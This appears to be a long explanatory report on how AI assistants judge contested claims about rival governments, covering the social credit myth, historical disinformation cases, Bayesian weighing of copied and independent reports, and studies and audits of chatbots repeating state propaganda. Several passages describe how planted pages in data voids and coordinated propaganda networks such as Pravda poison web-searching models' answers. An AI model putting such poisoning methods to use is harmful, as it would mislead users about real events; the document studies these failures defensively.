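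The story was three years old when Mike Pence called the system "Orwellian". In *On the Administration's Policy toward China*, Pence (2018) told an audience at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that China's rulers aimed to have the "so-called 'social credit score'" in place by 2020. To support this, he quoted a line he attributed to the official blueprint, about making it hard "for the discredited to take a single step" (Friends of Tibet, *US Vice President Mike Pence expresses concerns for human rights in Tibet*). The line describes a travel blacklist at least as well as a score. As the Atlantic Council noted, Pence also condemned the treatment of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region. That well-founded accusation would have made the rest of the passage easier to believe.

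### Why corrections did not stop it

Specialists tried to correct the story about China's social credit system. ChinaTalk's *Blending Fact and Fiction*, by a Dutch commentator who studies the system, describes an Australian television documentary that mixed social credit with street cameras and Xinjiang. Al Jazeera, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and a Dutch news programme reused it. A Dutch technology journalist who had repeated the myth on air explained that he couldn't read Chinese and had relied mainly on English sources. The commentator also spent 40 minutes telling a freelance journalist that there was no scoring system, but the resulting Spectator article still said that people gain and lose points.

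This is one side's account of those conversations, and the commentator was himself wrong when he told the journalist that only one or two local experiments used scores. Horsley counted a few dozen towns and cities.

The correction was also at a disadvantage because the myth fits what people correctly believe about the Chinese government. Even Daum's *Untrustworthy* notes that China has no free media or independent courts to slow down official experiments with new technology. When Creemers corrected a popular video about social credit, someone accused him of being naive or spreading propaganda.

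Both versions appear in academic writing, and the two July 2019 papers mentioned earlier show how each got there. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* catalogues things that have gone wrong with AI. It gives social credit two sentences, which repeat the detail about video games, and it cites a Wikipedia article as its source for the system. Nobody compiling scores of entries can research each one in depth.

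*Global AI Ethics*, which had Ahmed among its researchers, reviewed more than 800 academic works in over a dozen languages. It corrects the claim about a national score in China's social credit system and adds that the system does not use facial recognition. But it also wrongly states that the Chinese state was not using the system to make "socially consequential judgments about citizens". By then, courts had been using blacklists to keep debtors off planes for years. A model that learned only from this paper, though it is the better one, would be wrong about the blacklists despite being right about the score.

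The problem persists in newer papers. *State surveillance in the digital age* (2024) still describes a system "envisioned to rate individuals" and lists technologies it could include in future, such as facial recognition and age estimation. The words "envisioned" and "could" make these sentences hard to call false, but readers may still believe the myth after reading them.

### Seven other stories

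In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a 15-year-old called Nayirah told a group of US legislators that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators and leave them to die. Exiled Kuwaitis had already told similar stories. The occupation kept reporters away from the hospitals, so the public had only testimony to judge by. In December, Amnesty International repeated the claim and put the deaths at more than 300. In March 1991, after the Iraqis had left, ABC News interviewed hospital staff who contradicted the claim, and Amnesty retracted it in April. Americans did not learn until January 1992 that Nayirah was the Kuwaiti ambassador's daughter and that a public relations firm had helped prepare her testimony. Iraqi troops did kill civilians and loot hospitals, which made the invented part believable.

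*AIDS as an American weapon.* In July 1983, Patriot, a pro-Soviet newspaper in India, printed an anonymous letter claiming that the Pentagon had created AIDS at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The letter offered no proof, but Fort Detrick had been the centre of the US biological weapons programme until 1969. A Soviet weekly revived the story in 1985, citing Patriot, and the story spread to dozens of countries. In 1992, the head of Russian foreign intelligence admitted that the KGB was behind the campaign. Scientists later traced the virus to chimpanzees and found it in a blood sample taken in Kinshasa in 1959, before genetic engineering existed.

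*The campaign against Chinese vaccines.* From 2020, fake social media accounts told Filipinos that China's Covid-19 vaccine was worthless or dangerous. Nothing in the posts showed who was responsible. In 2022, Meta linked some other fake accounts to people associated with the US military. Reuters reported in June 2024 that the US military had run the vaccine campaign, citing interviews with former officials and an analysis of the accounts. A senior Pentagon official confirmed it. An assistant asked in 2021 whether the US military was behind the posts should have given that a low probability, even though it was true, because there was almost no public evidence for it.

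In September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins as weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. The alleged weapon became known as "yellow rain". The evidence was refugees' accounts and one laboratory's analysis of a leaf and twig. Other laboratories mostly failed to find the toxins in later samples, and the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that the yellow spots attributed to the attacks were bee droppings. By 1987, declassified documents had also shown that many of the interviews with refugees were weak evidence. The US government has never withdrawn the charge, and some refugees still believe they were attacked.

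A Russian émigré magazine reported a deadly accident at a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and in March 1980 the United States asked Moscow about it. The Soviet government admitted that anthrax had broken out there in 1979, but blamed bad meat. The outbreak had killed at least 66 people. Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. Two years later, Matthew Meselson's team published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site on a single day.

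In 2017, relatives abroad, reporters and Human Rights Watch began describing mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. By mid-2018, researchers had found local governments' building tenders and matched them to satellite images. That August, a Chinese delegate told a UN committee that there were no re-education centres. In October, Xinjiang's government wrote "vocational training" centres into its regulations and defended them in state media. This settled whether the camps existed, but outsiders still depend on estimates of how many people they held.

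Chinese officials first pointed to a market in Wuhan as the source of Covid-19, and by February 2020 some American politicians were asking about a virus laboratory in the same city. Many early cases clustered around the market, but nobody has publicly identified an infected animal there from before the outbreak, or a laboratory record of the virus. In 2025, the CIA leaned towards a laboratory origin with low confidence, while a World Health Organization advisory group found that the available evidence favoured an animal source but that it could not rule out the laboratory without more Chinese data. No good evidence has ever supported a Chinese spokesman's suggestion in March 2020 that the US Army brought the virus to Wuhan.

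### Which early signs helped

| Story | Outcome | Early public evidence besides testimony | Time until settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwaiti incubators | Exaggerated from something real | None | 5 months |
| AIDS as a US weapon | False | None | Nearly 9 years |
| Campaign against Chinese vaccines | True, kept secret | Posts by unknown authors | About 4 years |
| Yellow rain | Main physical evidence discredited | One laboratory's results | About 6 years, though some still dispute it |
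| Sverdlovsk | True but denied | An outbreak that Moscow confirmed | 12 years |
| Xinjiang camps | True but denied | Building tenders and satellite images | About a year |
| Origin of Covid-19 | Unresolved | Case locations, a nearby laboratory | Still open |

Denials were no help, since the accused governments denied true and false stories alike. The accuser's motives were a poor guide too: Washington had the same reasons to embarrass Moscow over Sverdlovsk as over yellow rain. Precise details can also mislead. Nayirah described a scene in a hospital, and the social credit story came with exact thresholds for a rental car and a Singapore travel permit. (Those thresholds were roughly right for Sesame Credit, which made the rest sound well researched.)

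The most useful sign that a claim was true was evidence that the accused government had produced for its own purposes. Officials in Xinjiang, for example, published tenders because they needed builders. The incubator and AIDS stories had no such evidence. The social credit story was based on an official document, but the document contained no citizen score, which anyone could have checked in 2015.

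Further investigation also helped tell the two accusations apart. At Sverdlovsk, it produced dates, addresses and a wind direction that were all consistent. With yellow rain, investigators mostly did not find the toxins in new samples, and the refugees' accounts became less certain. But this kind of evidence takes years to appear. In 1981 the two accusations looked much alike, and Meselson, who was right to doubt yellow rain, at first found the bad-meat explanation for Sverdlovsk plausible.

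### Why these cases give no base rate

Three of the seven stories turned out to be true, but this does not mean that about 43% of such claims are true. The seven are here because they are well documented and cover different outcomes, so they don't give the *base rate*, which is the share of all such claims that prove true. Someone who wanted to make Western accusations look unreliable could pick seven false stories like the one about the incubators. Any list would also leave out the thousands of minor rumours that nobody investigated.

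A proper estimate would need a list fixed in advance, such as every South Korean news report over ten years that North Korea had executed a named official or celebrity. Even then, false reports would be easier to settle than true ones, because a living person can reappear, while someone who was shot may never be seen again and North Korea rarely confirms such reports. In August 2013, the newspaper Chosun Ilbo reported that a firing squad had killed the singer Hyon Song-wol, but she appeared on North Korean television the following May. North Korea did announce the execution of Jang Song-thaek, the leader's uncle, in December 2013. Counting only the settled cases would therefore probably make the reports look less reliable than they are.

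## Weighing the evidence for each part of a claim

An assistant can't know whether a story that is still spreading will prove true, but it can judge how well the available evidence supports each part. In an invented example, several websites report that a closed state has shot its deputy trade minister for selling grain abroad. An assistant could assess the story in six steps.

1. Split the story into component claims. This one has four: the minister has lost his post, he is dead, the state executed him, and the grain was the reason.
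2. Find the earliest source for each part. News of the dismissal may come from a list of officials in a state newspaper, and the grain from a single exile website.
3. Ask how that source could know. "A contact in the capital" could be a clerk who saw the order or a trader who heard a rumour.
4. Count independent sources, not outlets.
5. Ask what evidence should exist if the claim were true. Someone else would start signing trade agreements, for example, and a grain scandal would probably bring down other people in the ministry.
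6. Give each part a probability.

The probabilities must be consistent with each other. If the state executed the minister, he is also dead and out of office, so the execution can't be more likely than the death. Suppose the assistant thinks the execution is 25% likely and that, if it happened, there is a 40% chance that grain was the reason. The whole headline is then 10% likely, while the dismissal alone might be 70% likely, a difference the user would miss if the assistant only called the story "unconfirmed".

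### Bayes' rule and the execution report

Bayes' rule specifies how much new evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9.

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

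Suppose that this state has executed about one in ten of the officials who disappeared from public view. That gives a *prior*, or starting probability, of 10%. Suppose also that the exile website would publish a report like this 30% of the time if the state had executed the official, and 10% of the time if the official was only ill or in disgrace. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds of an execution rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%.

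Five independent reports of the same quality each multiply the odds by 3, for a combined factor of 243. The odds become 243 to 9, or 27 to 1, which is a probability of about 96%. But if four of the five outlets copied the website, the probability stays at 25%. Once the website had published, those four would have run the story whether or not the minister was alive, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1.

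Independence doesn't make up for poor sources. Five independent reports, each only 1.5 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, would raise the claim's probability from 10% to 46%.

Reports often fall between independent and copied. Two newspapers may interview the same defector separately, and one may catch a mistake that the other misses. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence such reports add when each is right 65% of the time, using log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up. If the correctness of two reports from one source has a correlation of 0.3, a second agreeing report adds about half as much as an independent one, and a third adds less than a fifth. At a correlation of 0.6, the second adds about a quarter and the third almost nothing.

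Different kinds of evidence can also overlap. The minister's absence from a national parade is more likely if he is dead, so it seems to support the report, but it may also have started the rumour. If the website's contact saw the empty seat and guessed that he had died, an assistant that treats the report and the absence as separate evidence counts the absence twice.

Forecasting software already uses this approach. *LEAP* (2026) describes a method in which a language model starts from a base rate, estimates what each piece of evidence implies, groups pieces that share a source, and then applies Bayes' rule.

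### Denials and silence

The government now calls the story a malicious lie. Suppose it would say this 95% of the time if it had shot the minister and 98% of the time if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.98, or about 0.97, so the probability falls from 25% to 24%. This is why denials were no help in the historical cases.

A denial is stronger evidence when it comes from a government that sometimes admits to executions. If the state would deny a real execution only 40% of the time, the same denial would lower the probability that the execution happened to 12%.

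Evidence that comes with a denial needs its own likelihood ratio. Suppose state television shows the minister discussing that morning's news. The chance of such a broadcast might be 30% if he were alive and perhaps 1% if he were dead, allowing for fakery. The probability that he is dead would then drop from 25% to about 1%. If the government could easily show him but doesn't, that is a small reason for suspicion, and on the same estimates the probability rises to 32%. It should not rise further, because governments often ignore foreign rumours.

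A lack of confirmation from reporters works in a similar way. In an open country, journalists might have an 80% chance of confirming a real execution within a month, by calling relatives, colleagues and the prison. If a month passes with no confirmation, the probability that the execution happened falls from 25% to 6%. In a state where reporters can't work freely, the chance of confirmation might be 5%, so a month without it lowers the probability only to 24%.

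| Evidence, starting from a prior of 10% | Probability of the execution |
|---|---|
| One report | 25% |
| Five outlets copying one report | 25% |
| Two independent reports | 50% |
| Five independent reports | 96% |
| One report and a routine denial | 24% |
| One report and a denial from a government that often admits executions | 12% |
| One report and a month without confirmation, closed state | 24% |
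| One report and a month without confirmation, open country | 6% |
| One report, then the minister appears on television | 1% |

The inputs are guesses, so the difference between 24% and 25% isn't meaningful. The calculation is useful because the assistant has to state each guess separately, which lets a user dispute the guess about the website without disputing the whole answer.

### Grading the source and the information separately

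Intelligence analysts have long used a simpler tool, the Admiralty scale. John Godfrey, who ran British naval intelligence around the Second World War, is said to have devised it, and NATO countries still use a version. It gives each report a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility. In *Admiralty Scale*, a machine-readable version, the letters run from A ("completely reliable") to E ("unreliable"), and the numbers from 1 ("confirmed by other sources") to 5 ("improbable"). F and 6 mean that the source or the information can't be judged.

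The exile website has been right about some dismissals and wrong about others, so it might get a C. The execution is possible but unconfirmed, so the report as a whole would be C3.

Analysts grade a source's reliability separately from a report's credibility because a reliable source can be mistaken and an unreliable one can be right. The émigré magazine that reported the Sverdlovsk accident was hardly an authority, but there had been an accident. If an analyst marks a report as probably true because its source is reliable, anyone who considers both grades will count the source's reputation twice. A single combined grade would not distinguish a careful newspaper's unlikely story from a gossip site's plausible one.

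Rating the source separately from the information is useful because viral stories often reach users through respectable outlets. A newspaper rated B for reliability that quotes the exile website is reliable evidence that the website published the story, but the source for the execution is still the website. Five outlets that copied one another don't justify a credibility rating of 1, even though they may appear to confirm the report.

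A source's reliability grade can also depend on the subject. A state news agency may be accurate about who attended a meeting but useless as evidence on whether the state shot someone.

The grades F and 6 keep a lack of information from counting as a bad mark. A new website has no record, which is different from having a poor one. Language models can confuse the two. In examples from *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), a Llama model rated one site's credibility as low because it found no evidence that the site was reputable. It rated another site's credibility as medium because it mistook the site for a local newspaper.

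One weakness of the scale is that people interpret its grades differently. A US Army study, *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, examined what numbers intelligence officers attached to each grade and concluded that the evaluation procedures needed improvement. An assistant that uses the scale still has to judge how much more likely the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

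### How far a government's record should count

The 10% prior came from the state's past behaviour. The case for using such a record is that an assistant needs a starting estimate, and it would be unreasonable to use the same one for a state that has repeatedly shot ministers and a state that has no death penalty. Ignoring the record would make the answer less accurate without making it fairer.

The choice of prior matters most when evidence is thin, as it usually is for a viral story. After a single report of the kind described above, priors of 1%, 10% and 30% become 3%, 25% and 56%. After five independent reports, the same priors become 71%, 96% and 99%. An assistant biased against a government can therefore reach almost any conclusion from one anonymous report, depending on the prior it chooses, while appearing to reason carefully.

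There are good objections to relying on a state's record. It may include earlier accusations that nobody settled, so that one unproven story supports the next. It also depends on how much of the state's conduct has been disclosed or investigated. The United States has a long list of known covert operations partly because it declassifies documents and has investigative reporters. A more secretive government with the same conduct would appear to have a better record.

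Notoriety also attracts false stories. People readily believe bad stories about a feared government, so websites have more reason to publish rumours about it, and each report becomes weaker evidence. Suppose a worse record doubles the prior from 10% to 20% but halves the likelihood ratio from 3 to 1.5. One report then raises the probability to 27%, compared with 25% before. Someone who adjusts only the prior would get 43%.

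These objections justify using the record narrowly, but not ignoring it. The prior should come from settled cases of the same kind of act, preferably recent ones involving the same institution. A history of executing officials is relevant to a report of another execution, but it is very weak evidence about whether the same government released a virus or meddled in an election. Once the assistant has used the record to set the prior, it should not count the record again as evidence for the particular report.

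The assistant can check for prejudice by writing down the country's record without its name and deciding what prior any state with that record should get. If the prior changes when the name is added back, something other than the record is affecting it. When too few cases have been settled to give a base rate, the assistant can try a low and a high prior and see whether the conclusion holds under both.

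Models can also give their own prior too little weight. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) measured how much weight models kept on their original opinion after receiving outside information. In arithmetic tests, that weight was between 0.20 and 0.65, where a rational reasoner would have kept it at 1. Arithmetic is very different from politics, but the result suggests that a model with a sensible prior may still be swayed by the first confident document it reads.

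### How well models judge sources

To test which sources language models favour, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations, with each fact attributed to an invented source. The models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. That ranking is reasonable for a fact such as a date of birth, but when a government is accused of a crime, the official denial comes from the accused. A general preference for official sources would favour that denial, and would also give too much weight to a rival government's accusation.

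Older models also rated real outlets unreliably. According to *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), three models correctly identified the outlets that experts considered unreliable. But GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 also rated 75% and 66% of medium-credibility outlets as unreliable, and the models' errors varied with an outlet's political leaning. Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), lay annotators rated about 95% of mainstream news outlets trustworthy, while journalists judged 30% of them not credible.

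A model can identify the more reliable source and still not use that information when choosing which source to believe. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote scenarios in which two sources disagreed. One had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. They then swapped the two track records and checked whether the model changed sides, as it should if everything else is equal. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source and changed sides every time. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no effect on its choices. GPT-5.4 identified it every time, but the swap moved its choices by only 6 percentage points.

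### Whether models notice copies

Copying is common in ordinary news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. This is a minimum, because many matching articles were outside their sample. The matches were usually news agency stories, syndicated material or articles shared by newspapers with the same owner.

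They then gave four models false claims about invented people and asked whether each one was true. The table shows how often the models answered yes. In the last column, a note explained that all three reports were reprints of the same agency story.

| Model | One report | Three copies from different outlets | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
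| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation, and the note had little effect on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note and rejected every claim, including true ones. Its answers should have gone back to about 64%, because three copies of a report provide no more evidence than one. A model that behaved like this would dismiss an accurate agency story because many newspapers had carried it.

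None of these four models is current, but newer ones have made related mistakes. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026), the copies were medical papers that reported different results from the same clinical trial. GPT-5.5 correctly identified which of two papers came from a new trial in all ten attempts on each of three topics. But when separate tests asked it to weigh a second paper from the old trial, it counted that paper as independent support five times out of five. The tests covered few topics, so they show that the mistake happens but not how common it is.

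The way software lays out search results can have a similar effect. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented the same 160 words from one source to small models as either one record or four. Splitting the text raised its influence by 10 to 33 percentage points. A search tool that cuts a long article into several passages could accidentally make the article more persuasive.

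*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) used 1,635 controversial questions and 15,058 documents, and found that adding paraphrases of one document changed models' answers more, on average, than adding documents with distinct evidence. Schuster and colleagues found that showing a social media user's claim twice was enough to make models prefer it to a government agency's.

The best recent models can do the calculation itself. Shao and colleagues gave models 2,976 invented cases, each with six reports from two sources, and told them how reliable the reports were and how closely reports from the same source agreed. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but three answers. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three identical reports nearly three times the correct weight. When the researchers replaced some of the figures with verbal descriptions,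 Opus and Sol matched the exact answer in fewer than half of cases. Some of that drop was unavoidable, since the models no longer had all the information. A user asking about the deputy trade minister supplies no figures, so even a model that does the arithmetic perfectly still has to work out which reports were copied from others.

### Conflicting documents, and what helps

Models have also struggled when documents contradict each other. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built a test that mixes ambiguous questions with false and irrelevant documents. The best standard method they tried, using Llama 3.3 70B, gave exactly the right set of answers about 33% of the time. The test is now old, so the score is weak evidence of how well current models perform.

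Asking several models doesn't solve the problem if they all read the same material. In one experiment, *TriShieldRAG* (2026) gave models from three companies only false documents. Their agreement score was 0.96, and they were wrong 99% of the time. Three assistants that have all read the exile website aren't independent sources, just as three newspapers that copied it wouldn't be.

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to count each source once, but whether this helps depends on the model and the evidence. Krishna and colleagues tried a similar instruction on two medical topics, and it removed GPT-5.5's error in both. Shao and colleagues told models to use only the earliest report from each source. This improved Haiku's answers when the later reports were pure copies, but it made Opus's and Sol's answers worse when those reports contained new information, because both models followed the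 instruction and ignored that information. A gentler note did almost no harm. It explained that copies add nothing but that different original reports from one source may add something.

More detailed instructions about weighing evidence can also help. When Zhang and colleagues listed the facts about each source and added a rule for weighing them, two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters began to use the sources' histories. Swapping the histories moved each model's choices by about 65 points, up from 1 point for one model and 5 for the other. A smaller Qwen model still did not use the histories.

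Developers can also remove copies before the model reads anything. When Metales and colleagues showed models only one report from each group of copies, the models accepted 10 to 24 percentage points fewer of the copied lies and at most about 4 points fewer of the true claims. Finding the copies is harder. Their text-matching program caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that an AI had reworded. Flagging articles that contained no new names, dates or figures caught 81% to 91% of the reworded ones and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But this method found just 17% of the articles in which journalists had reworked a shared source, because journalists usually add details of their own.

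Schuster and colleagues instead trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer whether or not a claim was repeated, and combined this with an instruction to consider credibility. Together, the training and the instruction cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%, while the model kept most of its original preferences among sources.

None of these methods detects outlets that have secretly agreed to publish the same lie in their own words. Metales and colleagues simulated two sources that coordinated without copying each other, and removing copies made no difference. A state that runs several apparently unrelated websites can produce this pattern. An assistant then has to rely on judging how each website could know what it reports. If two sites have no plausible way to know what happened to the deputy trade minister, they add little evidence, even if their accounts are worded differently.

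## Searching the web and judging what comes back

An assistant can only weigh the reports it has found. If a story is newer than the model's training data, or few people have written about it, the answer depends largely on a web search that the user doesn't see.

### From the question to the citation

Suppose someone asks what happens to people in China if their social credit score drops. The assistant turns the question into one or more search queries, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages. The assistant selects some of the pages, summarises them and cites them with links. Stories about rival states can cause problems at every step.

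Searching for "social credit score drops" tends to return pages by people who believe in the score, because Chinese courts use other words for the measures they take against debtors. For some queries, almost no reliable pages exist, which researchers call a *data void*. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* that a single page can shape an answer in a data void. Their test pages appeared in 31% of answers, and only 26.8% of the test content that chatbots used or cited came with a warning. Asking in a sceptical tone helped only slightly.

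The ranked list may also lack the best reporting, because many news sites bar the programs that AI companies use to collect pages. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) reports that 60% of reputable news sites with a file of instructions for such programs barred at least one of them, up from 23% in September 2023. The share among misinformation sites was 9.1%. Compliance is voluntary, and a site that bars one program may admit another. Paywalls hide more of the reporting, while state media is usually free, so an assistant may be able to read all of a China Daily article about the courts but only the headline of a newspaper investigation.

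Copying between sites makes this worse. Lawfare, a US site on law and national security, describes how so many fringe outlets repeat false stories from the Russian operation Storm-1516 that the stories reach search results, where AI systems pick them up and reinforce them.

The pages an assistant chooses can differ considerably from those a search engine ranks highest. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and studied the AI summaries Google placed above the results. Nearly 30% of the sites cited in the summaries did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. The cited sites were more credible on average than the first-page ones, so the difference isn't necessarily bad. But a model may have trouble ignoring a poor page once it is in the input. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a reliable and an unreliable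 source and told them to ignore the unreliable one, but no model completely kept the unreliable material out of its summaries.

Summaries introduce errors of their own. Xu and colleagues split Google's summaries into 98,020 claims and compared them with the cited pages. The pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims, and another 7.0% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. The error rate was only weakly related to the quality of the sources, so an assistant that finds the right court document can still misreport it.

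A citation can make a poor source seem more credible than it is. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study from 2025, examined 34 chatbot answers that linked to the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread Russian propaganda. Only four used the links to support a false claim, but a third of the other 30 presented the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

### A debunking that repeats the myth

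Some pages correct a myth and repeat it further down. MS Advisory, a consultancy that sells social credit reviews to foreign companies, says near the top of its long page on the system that individuals have no unified score. A few paragraphs later, it says the system merges a person's financial, social and legal information into "a single numerical score", then calls the whole thing a patchwork of regional pilot projects. In the table that follows, citizens have scores, and low scores lead to slower internet. Further down, the page includes the national score in a list of myths.

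The page is also unclear about the law. According to its timeline, China introduced a "New Social Credit Law" in 2022, but according to an update at the end, the legislature had still not passed it by mid-2026.

A person who reads the whole page would probably notice the contradictions. But a search tool that cuts pages into passages might give the model only the table, which looks like the organised information a user wants. The model could then cite the page as evidence for the national score, even though the page debunks it.

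### The NPR and NewsGuard test

In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR published *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, which measured how often chatbots with web access repeat state propaganda. NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025, along with its fact-checks. The researchers wrote two questions about each story. One was neutral, such as "did this happen?", and the other assumed the story was true and asked why it had happened.

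In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, for a total of 180 answers. NPR ran the same questions through Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and collected the AI summaries that the first three displayed.

NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it corrected the story at the start, analysed the premise or the sourcing accurately, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and anything in between was "muddled". On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot that received it rejected the premise, and so did Google's AI summary.

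Meta AI gave one of the poorer answers when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. It attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point and described what the magazine had supposedly reported. Le Point had published no such story. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

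To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures to challenge a story. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. This standard is generous to search engines, because one good link is enough to pass even though the user still has to find and believe it. The chatbots still failed less often.

The AI summaries above search results debunked most of the stories overall, but they did so less often than the chatbots and left stories unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. The results vary too much between search engines to call "AI search" as a whole safe or unsafe.

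Google objected that the questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use, and that many of the answers counted as failures contained useful context and links. DuckDuckGo made a similar complaint. Google is right that the test can't show how often ordinary users receive a false answer, because that depends on how often they ask about such stories. But someone who has just seen the monastery story may well ask about it, and the test shows what happens when they do. Google's point about useful context applies mainly to chatbots. NPR found that they sometimes mixed helpful information into a misleading answer, while the search summaries tended not to.

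Both organisations have an interest in chatbots doing badly. NPR is a news publisher, and publishers lose visitors when people read an AI answer instead of clicking a link. NewsGuard sells its ratings and runs a rival chatbot, announced in June (NewsGuard, 2026), that costs $6 a month and uses only the 12,000 sources NewsGuard considers reliable. Its co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, said the company saw "an opening in the market" partly because chatbots are susceptible to foreign disinformation, according to ABC 17 News. A finding that the established chatbots did fairly well does not serve either organisation's interests, which makes it easier to believe.

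### NewsGuard's audit in English and Mandarin

NewsGuard had already published its own audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), in July 2026. It tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that Chinese state media or pro-China accounts had spread, five about Taiwan and five about the West. Each chatbot answered a neutral question and a leading one about each claim, in both languages. The table shows how often the answers contained false information.

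| Claims | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| About Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| About the West | 15% | 25% |
| All ten | 24% | 33% |

(The Mandarin figures don't quite fit together. With five claims in each group, the overall rate should be about 32%.)

A chatbot's answer can depend on the language of the search. Asked in English whether eight million Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te, the French company Mistral's chatbot found "no credible, widely reported evidence" of the petition. Asked in Mandarin, it said yes and cited Xinhua. On the same claim, Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews, an English-language site that belongs to a network of fake news sites. A French government agency says employees of Chinese state media run the network.

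Lin and Blachez think the chatbots did worse on Taiwan because few international outlets cover its local news, which leaves Chinese state media to fill the gap. This fits what researchers have found about data voids, but the audit did not test it. The Taiwan claims may instead have been harder to check.

The results for individual chatbots are less certain than the averages. Each gave only 20 answers to ordinary questions in each language, so Meta AI's rise from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin amounts to three answers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. The methods section also lists Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, both old versions by July 2026. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), a later audit of Chinese chatbots, reported a failure rate of 53%.

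NewsGuard's commercial interest matters more here than in the NPR test, because a poor result for the established chatbots helps sell its own. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticised an earlier NewsGuard report for withholding its full set of prompts and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In the paper's own test of four chatbots, which used 13 questions about claims from the Pravda network, with repeats from two cities, only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. But the two audits used different claims and chatbots, so the gap between 5% and 24% doesn't show that either is wrong. The English result roughly agrees with NPR's.

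### How often answers cite state media

In *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank with hawkish views on US adversaries, studied the links in chatbots' answers rather than the answers themselves. In October and November 2025, its researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, ending each one with "Cite your sources". They found links to "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of responses.

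FDD's own regional experts decided which outlets were state-aligned. They counted Al Jazeera, which is largely funded by the Qatari government and came up for 52% of questions. State Media Monitor also classifies Al Jazeera as state-controlled, so the label is defensible. But readers who learn that 57% of answers cited propaganda from US adversaries will probably think of Russia and China, whose state outlets appeared less often. China Daily came up for 20% of the Taiwan questions, and Pravda and TASS for 20% of the neutral questions on Ukraine.

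FDD blames paywalls and blocked crawlers for the high figures, and cites a survey in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their articles for answers. This explanation is plausible but can't be the only one. When the researchers asked neutral questions on Gaza through the developer API, citations of Turkey's state news agency fell from 14 to 2, although newspapers' paywalls were presumably the same.

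Other studies used different definitions and got lower figures. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI models, found state-controlled sources in 35% of four chatbots' answers on foreign policy. The startup graded the answers with its own AI model and has a commercial interest in showing that such evaluations are needed.

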